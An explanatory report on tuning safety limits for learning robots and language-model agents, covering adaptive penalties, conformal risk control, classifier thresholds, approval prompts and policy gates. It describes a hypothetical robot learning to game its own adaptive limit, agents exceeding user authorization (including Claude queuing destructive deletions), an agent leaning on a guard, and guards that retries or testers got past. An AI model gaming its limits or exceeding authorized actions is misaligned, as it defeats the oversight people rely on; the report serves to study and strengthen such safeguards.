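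The plain method oscillated or overshot in most of the simulated environments Stooke and colleagues tried. Adding the proportional term removed most of the swings and gave combinations of high reward and low violation that the plain method didn't reach at any *K*_I they tested. Each result was an average of only four runs.

*Saute RL* reports no significant difference on its tasks between PID control and the plain method, even after a lot of tuning. On the CarGoal driving task, the plain method had a higher average cost than PID control (16.7 compared with 13.7) but a lower 99th percentile (64 compared with 83).

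Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, address the same delay by adding an extra penalty that applies only while the system is over its limit:

effective penalty = λ + α × excess ÷ (sensitivity)²

Sensitivity is how strongly the cost responds to small changes in the policy, and α sets how much of the excess to correct at once. If a small change would greatly reduce the cost, the extra penalty is small, which avoids overshooting. The extra penalty disappears once the system meets the limit, so it doesn't change which policy is best. On simulated navigation and locomotion tasks, the method returned to safety faster than earlier ones and kept more of the reward. Belouadah and colleagues also measured how long each recovery took and how often violations occurred. An operator could track both for any self-adjusting penalty.

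All of these methods aim only to bring the expected cost down to the limit by the end of training, and the system may exceed the limit many times while it learns.

### Learning the back-off from simulated violations

Chemical engineers have the problem that a controller can meet a limit on average and still break it, loosely speaking, about half the time. Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, solve this by learning a back-off through trial and error in simulation, instead of calculating one from instrument errors:

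1. They train a controller with no back-off.
2. They simulate many runs and measure how much each limited quantity varies. The initial back-off is the gap between its average and a high percentile.
3. They multiply the back-offs by a trial factor, retrain the controller, and count how many of 1,000 simulated runs break any limit at any time.
4. They use the results to choose a better factor, and repeat until just enough of the runs are free of violations.

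The target was for at least 99% of runs to stay within every limit, with 99% confidence. With 1,000 simulated runs, this means at most two can break a limit. A larger back-off would also meet the target but would reduce performance unnecessarily.

The method was tested on a simulated bioreactor that produces a natural food coloring. Almost half of the runs broke a limit without back-offs, and none did with them. The back-offs lowered the final concentration of the product by only about 2%, from 0.167 to 0.163. The search took no more than 13 rounds.

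The robot's operator could use the same method to check the 0.10 m allowance from the setpoint calculation. A simulator in which wet pavement affects both the brakes and the sensors might show that the robot needs 0.13 m.

The guarantee covers the probability that a whole run stays within its limits, which is more useful than a guarantee about average cost. But it applies only to the simulator. In a second experiment, Petsagkourakis and colleagues built the simulator from just eight runs of data, so it could easily miss an unusual condition. Trying several back-offs also makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck, so the operator should test the chosen one on new simulations.

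### Adjusting a threshold as the system learns

*Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Günster, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes D-ATACOM, a method that adjusts the limit during training. The robot learns to predict how much it will violate its constraints, and avoids actions for which a cautious version of that prediction exceeds a threshold δ. After each training episode, the algorithm lowers δ if the actual violations were over a set budget and raises it if they were under.

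The researchers compared this with several fixed thresholds on a simulated robot arm playing air hockey:

| Threshold | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed and strict | The robot explored too little, so it learned the task slowly and was also slower to learn what was safe |
| Fixed and loose | The robot explored freely but violated its constraints more |
| Adaptive | The threshold started high and settled at a lower value, giving a good balance of performance and safety |

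The adaptive threshold worked badly when the budget was unachievable. In another task, a cart had to carry an upright pole to a target. When the budget was too low, the threshold fell toward zero, and the cart stayed at its starting point and balanced the pole. A method that adjusted a penalty instead was less affected, because a high enough reward can outweigh a penalty, unlike a limit. Günster and colleagues suggest that the threshold's stricter behavior is preferable where safety is critical.

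They give experimental evidence for the adjustment rule but no guarantee about how often the robot will violate its constraints. The robot is also difficult to train outside a simulator because it has to enter unsafe situations to learn which ones to avoid.

D-ATACOM reacts after violations have occurred. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, tightens the threshold in advance if conditions are about to change faster than the system can adapt. The method forecasts the size of the coming change and divides it by the largest change from which the system has reliably recovered before. If the ratio is above 1, the limit on an action's predicted risk becomes stricter:

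threshold = normal threshold − strength × (ratio − 1)

Suppose the normal threshold is 0.30, the strength is 0.2, and the forecast change is 1.5 times as large as the system can handle. The threshold then falls to 0.20. It returns to 0.30 when the forecast improves but never goes higher, even after a long quiet period. In simulated highway merging with frequent changes in traffic, the method reduced violations mainly in the period shortly after each change. It can't help with changes that the forecast misses.

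Zuo and He consider an agent that doesn't know its thresholds and must estimate them from noisy measurements. They average the most recent data over a window that grows with time, so the estimate can follow changes without discarding too much data. A cautious version adds a safety margin that halves each time the amount of data quadruples. They prove that total violation over *T* episodes grows roughly in proportion to √*T*, so the average per episode shrinks toward zero. But the method requires measurements of the threshold itself, and a robot can only measure how close it came to someone, not what distance would have been too close.

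### Setting a limit with conformal risk control

**Conformal methods** come from statistics, where researchers developed them to put reliable error ranges around predictions. Newer versions can set a limit directly. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) describes a way to choose a limit once from a set of past episodes. Each episode has a loss between 0 and 1 at every possible setting, and the operator picks the least restrictive setting that satisfies:

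(total loss in *n* past episodes + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ target

The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next episode will be as bad as possible.

Suppose the robot's operator wants a limit that interrupts at most 1 trip in 1,000. The loss is 1 if the limit would have acted on a trip and 0 otherwise. With 10,000 trips in the log, the total loss can be at most 9, since (9 + 1) ÷ 10,001 is just under 0.001. The widest limit that qualifies is about 0.35 m, because 9 trips came closer than that. This method has the same weakness as setting a limit by percentile.

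Controlling close passes this way would be harder. The operator would have to know how close the robot would have come on each trip under every possible limit, which would require a realistic simulator.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that the expected loss on the next episode is guaranteed to be at or below the target if two conditions hold. First, the episodes must be exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect their probability. This would not be true if the sidewalks were getting busier. Second, making the setting stricter must never increase the loss in any episode. The expectation also averages over all the logs the operator might have collected, so the expected loss under a limit based on an unusually quiet log can exceed the target.

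The second condition can easily fail. A wider distance limit might prevent some collisions with pedestrians but cause others, such as a cyclist running into the robot when it brakes. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that the expected loss can then be almost as high as the maximum possible. One solution is to replace each episode's loss at a given setting with its highest loss at that setting or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee, but the chosen setting can be far too cautious.

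*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with a milder correction that adjusts the average loss instead of each episode's loss. The milder correction's guarantee holds only as the amount of data becomes very large. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee can instead be based on stability, meaning that adding or removing one episode wouldn't change the outcome much. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) applies the adjustable setting to the policy itself and chooses the setting using data from a policy already known to be safe.

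### Updating a limit after every episode

Other conformal methods keep adjusting, so they don't require conditions to stay the same. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, widen a prediction's error range whenever the true value falls outside it, and narrow the range slightly whenever the value falls inside. They do this by adjusting the error rate α used to calculate the range:

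new α = old α + γ × (target error rate − error)

The error is 1 if the range missed and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. With a larger step, the range adapts faster but is less steady.

In a test on the volatility of 12 stocks, with a target error rate of 10%, the method stayed close to the target on all of them. A version that didn't adapt failed badly on some, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

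The average error rate approaches the target in the long run, whatever the data. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the usual one, since it holds only on average over the whole stream of data. With the settings Gibbs and Candès used, the average is guaranteed to be within one percentage point of the target only after about 18,000 predictions, or more than 70 years of daily stock data. The method did much better than this worst case in their tests.

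*Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar update to adjust decisions directly. In one experiment, a simulated robot crossed a crowd of pedestrians whose movements came from real video. The algorithm adjusted how strongly the robot avoided people, with the aim of keeping it at least 2 m from the nearest person on average. The robot reached its goal faster than one using Gibbs and Candès's method, and it avoided collisions if the step size was large enough. With a step size close to zero, it adapted too slowly and hit people.

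Because that target is an average, a robot could meet it by spending half its time 4 m from people and the other half touching someone.

### A worked update for the delivery robot

Suppose the operator lets the robot's distance limit adjust after every trip (the figures are invented). The event to control is a clearance under 0.20 m, the target is 1 event per 1,000 trips, and the step is 0.05 m:

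new limit = old limit + 0.05 m × (event − 0.001)

The event is 1 if the robot came within 0.20 m of someone during a trip and 0 otherwise. Each event therefore widens the limit by 0.04995 m, or about 5 cm, and each trip without one narrows it by 0.00005 m. If the limit starts at 0.35 m, one event moves it to about 0.40 m, and it returns to 0.35 m after 999 trips without another.

The step size matters here too. With a step of 0.001 m, it would take 50 events to widen the limit by 5 cm.

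Lekeufack and colleagues' guarantee requires a safe setting, one that keeps events at or below the target rate. Suppose that no events happen when the limit is 0.80 m or wider. The limit can then never go above 0.85 m, because an event can raise it by at most 0.05 m from just below 0.80 m. Starting from 0.35 m, there is room for ten such increases, plus any that quiet trips have offset. The number of events in *t* trips is therefore at most:

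0.001 × *t* + 10

The maximum is 20 events in 10,000 trips (2 per 1,000) and 110 in 100,000 trips (1.1 per 1,000). These maximums hold even if the crowds change or someone chooses the worst sequence of trips. But all ten extra events could happen in one afternoon, and touching someone counts the same as passing at 0.19 m.

This target is also too generous. The curve fitted to the shadow log predicts about 2.7 passes under 0.20 m in 10,000 trips with no limit, which is well below 1 in 1,000. The algorithm would therefore keep loosening the limit until it reached zero, after roughly 7,000 to 10,000 trips, leaving the robot with no protection even though the guarantee still held.

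The operator can prevent this with a lower target and a floor of 0.35 m, the distance given by the setpoint calculation. A floor doesn't affect the guarantee, because it can only make the limit wider than the formula would. A ceiling could break the guarantee, because events at the ceiling would no longer tighten the limit.

The guarantee also fails if no safe setting exists. Suppose that on 2 trips in 1,000, a child walks up to the robot after it has stopped. No distance limit can prevent these approaches, so the limit would widen by about 5 cm every 1,000 trips until the robot could hardly move. The operator should exclude events that the limit can't affect, or count them separately.

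### Near misses, not disasters

These guarantees need far more data when the target is very low:

| Method | Trips needed for a target of 1 in 1,000 | Trips needed for a target of 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Learned back-off, with 99% confidence and no failures in simulation | About 4,600 | About 4.6 million |
| Conformal risk control, with no losses in the log | 999 | 999,999 |
| The robot's update rule, for its bound to fall to twice the target | 10,000 | 10 million |

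A more basic problem with rare disasters is that the update rule widens the limit only after an event. If the event were a collision and the target were 1 in a million trips, the robot would have to hit someone before the limit widened by 5 cm. A million trips without a collision would then cancel that change.

The rule is better suited to frequent, harmless near misses. Even then, the algorithm wouldn't respond if the robot started passing people faster and more of those passes became collisions.

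### Late reports

The robot's update rule assumes that the operator knows the outcome of each trip before the next one starts. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) notes that an agent using this kind of method sees the true outcome of its predictions only after a delay. A short delay, such as waiting to see where a pedestrian walks, does little harm, but a long one can make the limit overshoot, as a slow penalty can.

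Suppose staff find close passes by reviewing video, and each event enters the log 500 trips after it happens. A new crowd pattern then causes one event every 50 trips, so ten events happen before the first one affects the limit. Even if widening the limit by 0.10 m would have solved the problem, those ten events eventually widen it by about 0.50 m. The limit then takes around 10,000 trips without an event to return to its starting value.

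A typical sign of this problem is a limit that keeps tightening after near misses have stopped, then slowly loosens until they start again. The operator can check for this by comparing the dates of near misses with the dates it changed the limit. Adjusting the limit in smaller steps reduces the overshoot but also slows the response to real danger. It is safer to stop the limit from loosening while reports are outstanding.

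### Loosening in quiet periods

A quiet period may mean that the robot is safer, or only that fewer people are around. Suppose the limit has no floor and is at 0.50 m when winter begins. After 6,000 trips on nearly empty sidewalks, it has fallen to 0.20 m, less than the 0.25 m the robot needs to stop. When the crowds return in spring, the limit triggers a stop too late, and it widens again only after the robot has come dangerously close to people.

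Some training methods also loosen safety margins on very little evidence. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that plans using a learned simulator and adds a safety margin to its predicted costs in case the simulator is wrong. The margin shrinks after any episode whose real cost is below the limit. In complex tasks, the algorithm measures that cost from a single episode. Shrinking the margin helps the agent avoid needless caution, since a fixed margin can be much too large. But one uneventful episode provides almost no information about rare events.

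The clearest sign that empty streets are lowering the limit is that it falls steadily while the number of encounters also falls. The operator can avoid much of this problem by updating the limit after each encounter instead of each trip, so that trips without encounters don't change it. Many operators would also want a person to approve any loosening.

Quiet periods can also erase evidence of past danger. Learning systems usually store only a limited amount of recent experience, so as a robot gets safer, uneventful episodes gradually replace its records of failures. Günster and colleagues keep violations in a separate store and include some in every training batch. An operator who adjusts a limit from recent logs can similarly keep records of old close passes and check any looser limit against them.

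### A system that influences its own limit

If a system continues to learn while its limit adjusts, it may learn behavior that changes the limit. Suppose training rewards the robot for the number of deliveries it makes over several thousand trips. A looser limit allows more deliveries, and trips without events loosen the limit. The robot could get more reward by passing people at 0.21 m, which is close enough to save time but doesn't count as an event. The log would contain no events, so the limit would loosen by 5 cm every 1,000 trips.

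The robot could also learn to be careful for 999 trips and then pass very close to someone when doing so saved the most time, which would meet the target of 1 in 1,000 exactly. Lekeufack and colleagues' guarantee would hold in both cases, because it covers any sequence of events, including a deliberately chosen one, as long as the log counts those events.

This kind of learning would probably be visible in the data. Clearances might bunch just above 0.20 m, or events might cluster on trips where a close pass saved the most time. The operator can also train a second version of the robot with a fixed limit and compare the two at the same setting. If the version with the adjustable limit has many more passes just above 0.20 m, it has probably learned to influence the limit.

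The most direct way to prevent this is to change the limit only between training runs and not reward the system for what happens after the change. The system then gains nothing in training from a looser limit later. The operator should also measure events with sensors and software that the system can't affect. Decisions to loosen the limit should use the full distribution of clearances, so that a thousand passes at 0.21 m don't count as a thousand safe trips.

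## Setting permission rules and classifier thresholds for language-model agents

Many language-model agents have permission rules, which list the tools an agent may use and what it may do with them. Some also have policy checks, which compare a proposed action with a company's rules before the action takes effect. Many developers use a classifier, a model that scores each request or action for danger, and block anything that scores above a threshold.

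### How rare harm affects the choice of threshold

Suppose an agent takes a million actions, 100 of which are harmful, and the operator can set the classifier's threshold at 0.70 or 0.90.

| Threshold (invented data) | Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 80 (80%) | About 5,000 (0.5%) | 98% |
| 0.90 | 60 (60%) | About 500 (0.05%) | 89% |

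Harmless actions are so common that a false-block rate of 0.5% produces 5,000 mistaken blocks. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.70 catches 20 more harmful actions and blocks 4,500 more harmless ones, or 225 for each extra catch. The lower threshold is better only if preventing one harmful action is worth more than 225 interruptions. Preventing the deletion of a customer database probably is, but preventing a message in the wrong internal channel probably isn't.

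The answer also depends on how common harm is. If 10,000 of the million actions were harmful, the same move would block only about two harmless actions for each additional harmful action it caught. The same classifier can therefore need different thresholds for different groups of users. For example, Anthropic offers less restrictive classifiers to security professionals who qualify for its Cyber Verification Program. If vetting removes most people who intend harm, almost every action blocked in that group would be harmless.

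### Finding a better threshold in the log

An operator who logs the score of every action, including the allowed ones, can look for a better threshold between the two. The method is to divide the log into bands by score, have people review a sample from each band near the threshold, and estimate how many harmful actions each band contains. In this example, a complete review would find:

| Score (invented data) | Actions | Harmful actions | Harmless actions for each harmful one |
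|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | 560 | 60 | 8 |
| 0.80 to under 0.90 | 1,000 | 15 | 66 |
| 0.70 to under 0.80 | 3,520 | 5 | 703 |
| Under 0.70 | 994,920 | 20 | About 50,000 |

A threshold of 0.80 would catch 75 harmful actions and block 1,485 harmless ones. Compared with 0.70, it would miss 5 more harmful actions but block 3,515 fewer harmless ones.

Small samples give only a rough idea of these numbers. A sample of 200 actions from the band just under 0.90 would typically include 3 harmful ones, a result consistent with anywhere from 3 to 43 harmful actions in the whole band. The band contains only 1,000 actions, so the operator could review them all.

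In the lowest band, however, a random sample of 1,000 actions would have a 2% chance of including any of the 20 harmful ones. Even if the sample contained none, by the rule of three, the band could still contain almost 3,000 harmful actions. Sampling near the threshold can improve the threshold, but finding harmful actions that the classifier scores as safe requires incident reports and tests with known harmful actions.

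Reviewers' mistakes also matter more when harm is rare. If reviewers wrongly called 1% of harmless actions harmful, the band from 0.70 to 0.80 would appear to contain about 40 harmful actions instead of 5. A second reviewer should therefore check every action that the first one calls harmful. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) changed 5.3% of their original labels after manually reviewing 600 agent runs.

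This review is easier in one respect than reviewing the delivery robot's trips, because the log keeps blocked commands and a reviewer can judge what they would have done. But the scores are less dependable than distances. A retrained classifier may score the same action differently, so the operator has to repeat the review for each new version.

### False blocks in Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic uses what it calls constitutional classifiers to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds for several versions so that each would refuse 0.1% of conversations in the public WildChat dataset. This is a percentile limit, like the hospital's alarm ranges. But on real traffic, one version calibrated this way refused 0.073% of requests and another refused 0.038%.

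The researchers then ran their final two-stage system in shadow mode for a month, starting December 1, 2025, on requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first stage checks the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes about 5.5% of conversations to a classifier that uses more computing power. The system would have refused 0.05% of requests. The first threshold can allow many false alarms because each one uses some computing power but doesn't affect the user.

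Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues tested their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic, and the drop from that figure is about a third.

There is less evidence on protection. Paid testers who tried to get past the older design had 13 serious successes in 695,000 attempts, compared with 1 in 198,000 attempts against the final system. If the final system were no better than the older one, there would be about a 12% chance of seeing one success or none. This imbalance is common because ordinary traffic provides plenty of data on false blocks but very little on missed harms.

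### A classifier for a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve each command or file change. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described a mode that hands these decisions to a classifier. Actions that only read or search files skip the classifier, as do edits within the user's project, which the user can review later. The classifier checks most other actions with a fast first stage that errs toward blocking. A slower second stage then reasons about any action the first stage flagged.

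| Classifier | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Harmful actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In a hypothetical million actions, 100 of them harmful, the classifier's first stage alone would catch about 93 of the harmful actions and wrongly block 85,000 others. Both stages together would catch about 83 and wrongly block 4,000. Adding the second stage therefore misses about 10 more harmful actions but avoids 81,000 mistaken blocks. The 17% miss rate for both stages is very uncertain because it comes from about 9 missed actions among 52 real cases in which the agent went further than the user had authorized. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

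In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as authorized by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no revision whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

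A false block in auto mode does fairly little damage because the agent receives the reason for the denial and usually finds another way to continue. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, three independent mistakes in a row would be extremely rare. Three consecutive denials therefore suggest that the agent keeps attempting something dangerous or that the classifier keeps misclassifying actions in the same task.

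The denial rate alone doesn't show whether the classifier is useful. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto included a denial, and treats this as evidence that the classifier was useful. But with a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one denial. Gusto would need to review a sample of the denials to see whether the blocked actions were harmful.

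### Approval prompts that people accept by habit

The main alternative to the classifier is a person clicking "approve". Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave a figure of 97% in August. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because an attentive user should approve nearly everything if dangerous commands are rare.

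In a controlled experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for what they believed was an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers caught just 6 commands that the classifier allowed, so using both would have caught 943.

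Early in a session, testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts they rejected about 5%. The drop is consistent with habit, though testers who click quickly may also see more prompts. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake couldn't harm their own projects, so developers guarding their own systems might do better. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

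Many users had also made the prompts inert. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had created a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. In most cases, the rule allowed either every command or a programming language such as Python, which can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Auto mode ignores these broad rules because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier.

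Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. It also excludes unflagged sessions, so it can't give the rate of harm across all sessions.

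If people pay less attention with each prompt, showing them fewer prompts should make each one more useful. According to Vorwerck, before auto mode existed, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built a tool that automatically approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person. Nuro's engineers also banned the most dangerous commands, such as deleting whole folders, so neither a person nor a classifier had to judge them.

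### Checking policy before an action

A short program can enforce a precise rule without a score or a threshold. *Reason Less, Verify More*, published in July 2026, tested four such programs, called gates, on 50 simulated airline tasks. If a change broke a gate's rule, the gate blocked it and returned the reason.

With the gates, the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 61.2% to 71.6% over 250 runs. The gain came entirely from the 18 tasks on which a gate acted, where success rose from 33% to 67%. Success fell slightly on the other 32 tasks. The 95% range for the overall gain was 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points, and the researchers didn't repeat the test. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, improved from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second test with 750 runs found nearly the same gain.

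The researchers then audited each gate, along with a fifth they had left out of the main test. They counted a block as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the blocked change.

| Gate | Blocks | Correct blocks | Change in success rate without the gate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | −2 |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | +3 |
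| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | +3 |
| Basic economy rules | 18 | 15 | +6 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | +4 |

Overall, 80% of the blocks were correct, but the baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42. An operator should therefore measure false blocks separately for each rule. The passenger-count gate was right every time, yet success rose when the researchers removed it. The increase may be due to chance, but a correct block doesn't guarantee that the agent finds another solution. On one task, the same gate repeatedly blocked the smaller model, which failed all five attempts.

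These results may be somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the same tasks to write and test the gates. On eight tasks chosen for their many violations, the smaller model gained 30 points instead of 12. The gates' explanations may also have helped the agent, separately from the blocks.

A gate also needs access to the facts that decide whether an action is allowed. Wu and Gong give the example of a user who asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a colleague. One file in it is restricted to managers and human resources staff, but nothing visible to the agent indicates this. The researchers wrote 60 risky cases like this and 60 safe ones. Five models broke the policy in 54 to 59 of the risky cases and made mistakes in 2 to 8 of the safe ones. A filter that used only content was correct 68.8% of the time, compared with 93.0% for a checker that had information on who each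 person was and who could see each file.

The researchers designed both the cases and the checker, so conditions were favorable. Still, the gap suggests how reviewers could diagnose a poor classifier. If harmful and harmless actions get similar scores, changing the threshold won't help much, and the classifier probably needs more information.

### Whether agents lean on the guard

A higher success rate is not enough to show that a guard has made an agent more careful. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, used GPT-5 to judge three models' runs on simulated airline and retail tasks. They found violations, such as misstating a policy, in 27–78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes.

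*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, August 2026) compared two guards on an agent running on OpenAI's GPT 5.4. The first, PolicyGuard, checks each change to a customer's record when the agent proposes it. The second, PolicyGuide, turns the entire policy into a flowchart. Before the agent answers each customer message, another model finds the first step the agent hasn't completed and prompts the agent to do it.

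The researchers counted near misses much as Rabinovich and colleagues did. The count was zero for telecom tasks under every arrangement because the automatic check couldn't detect most of the steps that matter in those tasks, so the researchers wrote a separate list of required steps and their order.

| Result | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline changes without a required look-up | 25.4% | 32.5% | 15.6% |
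| Retail changes without a required look-up | 47.6% | 47.3% | 34.7% |
| Telecom runs with the right outcome and every required step | 17.5% | 13.1% | 56.2% |
| Airline tasks solved in all four attempts | 46% | 58% | 62% |

With PolicyGuard, the agent solved more airline tasks but skipped more look-ups. It may have skipped them because it relied on the guard to flag any problems. The agent could have picked up this habit during a conversation, after the guard corrected it. It couldn't have learned it in training, as a robot trained with a safety filter can, because it hadn't trained with the guard.

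The researchers' choice of tasks could also explain the increase. They counted only tasks that ended correctly, and PolicyGuard turned some failures into successes. If the agent had always skipped look-ups on those tasks, adding them would raise the rate without any change in its behavior. The other results offer little evidence of leaning. The retail rate barely moved, and the drop in fully correct telecom runs, from 28 to 21 out of 160, could easily be chance.

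An operator could test whether the agent relies on the guard by running the same tasks with and without it, then comparing how often the agent looks things up before and after the guard's first intervention in each conversation. If the agent doesn't know about the guard at the start, the rates should match until that intervention. A difference that appears only afterward would suggest that the agent is relying on the guard. The comparison should include tasks that fail.

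PolicyGuide reduced skipped steps in every domain where the researchers could measure them, but it added $0.34 to $0.56 per task and made conversations take five to six times as long. It is also easy to override, because it blocks the first unauthorized change after each customer message but generally lets the agent retry immediately. In a stress test, all 182 forced retries went through. PolicyGuard was better at preventing forbidden changes and had a perfect record on the airline tasks where the agent was supposed to refuse. An operator could use workflow guidance to reduce skipped steps and a strict gate for the changes that matter most.

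### How a rule change can break ordinary work

A robot can still do everything it could do before when its distance limit is loosened, but loosening a permission rule can stop an agent from doing something it used to do. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives a small example of how this happens with permission rules.

Suppose an agent may delete file A once and file B once. The system checks its rules in order and uses the first one that fits. Rule 1 permits one deletion of B and rule 2 permits one deletion of A, so the agent can delete the files in either order. Someone then widens rule 1 to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, that uses up rule 1, and no rule is left for B. The agent can also now delete A twice. A test that deletes B first would still pass despite both problems.

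The researchers made 67 systematic alterations to policies and checked the results:

| Result of the alteration | Policies |
|---|---|
| Lost some useful work | 22 |
| Permitted too much | 5 |
| Both | 2 |
| No change in the results | 31 |
| Invalid policy that the system rejected | 7 |

Artificially altered rules lost useful work about four times as often as they permitted too much, but real revisions may go wrong in different proportions. The researchers also wrote a separate set of 51 revisions, of which 21 preserved every existing workflow and 30 broke at least one. Their automatic checker, which compares the old and new rules for every possible sequence of actions, approved all 21 and none of the 30.

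The checker also approved a real change by the developers of Dyad, an open-source app builder, who raised an agent's quota from five free messages to ten. But a change that preserves existing workflows can still be unsafe. In another example, raising an agent's quota for sending a report preserved every workflow but also let the agent send the report twice.

An operator without such a checker can replay logged tasks under the new rules, keeping the actions in their original order. This will find logged workflows that the new rules would break, but not workflows the agent hasn't tried yet. The operator should also replay known near misses and forbidden actions to see whether the new rules allow any of them.

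### Limits that developers have moved

No published case appears to show a developer moving an existing limit on a language-model agent because of logged near misses. The closest example of a moved limit involves Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched with almost all biology questions blocked and redirected to a less capable model. SC Media reported that Anthropic called the model's guardrails "still stricter than would be ideal" at launch, and that security researchers complained that the model refused harmless tasks such as reading a blog post.

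*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced redirected biology requests by about 85% in tests. The classifier still blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, a zone Anthropic calls a safety margin. This margin works like a back-off, and Anthropic had deliberately made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

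Anthropic said it made the change because of the number of false positives. It also said it verified that the new classifier still generally blocks harmful requests, but the announcement doesn't include miss rates from before and after the change. So outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a looser limit.

User complaints are one source of evidence about false blocks, but only if users can see the safeguard. In June 2026, Anthropic apologized for hiding one set of Fable 5 safeguards from users (quoted in Willison, 2026). The company had reasoned that hidden safeguards could be narrower and have very few false positives, but it later called this "the wrong tradeoff" and made them visible. When safeguards are hidden, the measured number of false positives may also be too low, because users can't report them.

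Anthropic used near misses to set up auto mode. The 52 real cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused an action, which makes it a near miss, or someone had flagged the action afterward. The company tuned the classifier's first stage to catch more of these cases. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, Anthropic later strengthened it, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

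Anthropic has also described three dangerous actions that auto mode blocked inside the company. In one, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 computing units and had queued deletions that would have interrupted training jobs on hundreds of processors. The company presents these as successes for the classifier. It doesn't say whether it changed any limit as a result, or how many similar actions scored just below the threshold and went ahead.

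## Deciding when to loosen or tighten, and who decides

People can use a close call that ends well to argue for a looser limit or a tighter one. In the invented log, the delivery robot came within 0.35 m of someone on 9 trips and touched nobody. One manager might conclude that pedestrians reliably step aside, and another that the robot was lucky. If they have this argument only after seeing the data, they will often settle on the more convenient answer. Agreeing beforehand on a rule and on who applies it helps.

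### Why a near miss can look like proof of safety

Both managers are partly right, because the nine passes are evidence about both how often close passes happen and how likely each one is to end in contact. Suppose the operator had expected one such pass in 10,000 trips, and thought the chance of contact on each was equally likely to be 1% or 5%. Nine passes without contact slightly favor the lower figure, so the average estimate falls from 3.0% to 2.6%. But because there were nine passes instead of one, the expected number of contacts in 10,000 trips rises from 0.03 to about 0.24, which makes the robot look about eight times as dangerous as before.

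People tend to notice only what is reassuring about a near miss. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. The near-miss manager, who was saved by luck, got ratings similar to those of the successful one, and both differed significantly from the manager whose mission failed.

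The researchers then tested whether near misses affect later choices. In one experiment, everyone saw the same failure data, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. Across these studies, people with near-miss information chose the riskier option more often. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that these people felt safer without necessarily believing that failure had become less likely. In the calculation above, by contrast, the operator has a reason for changing each estimate.

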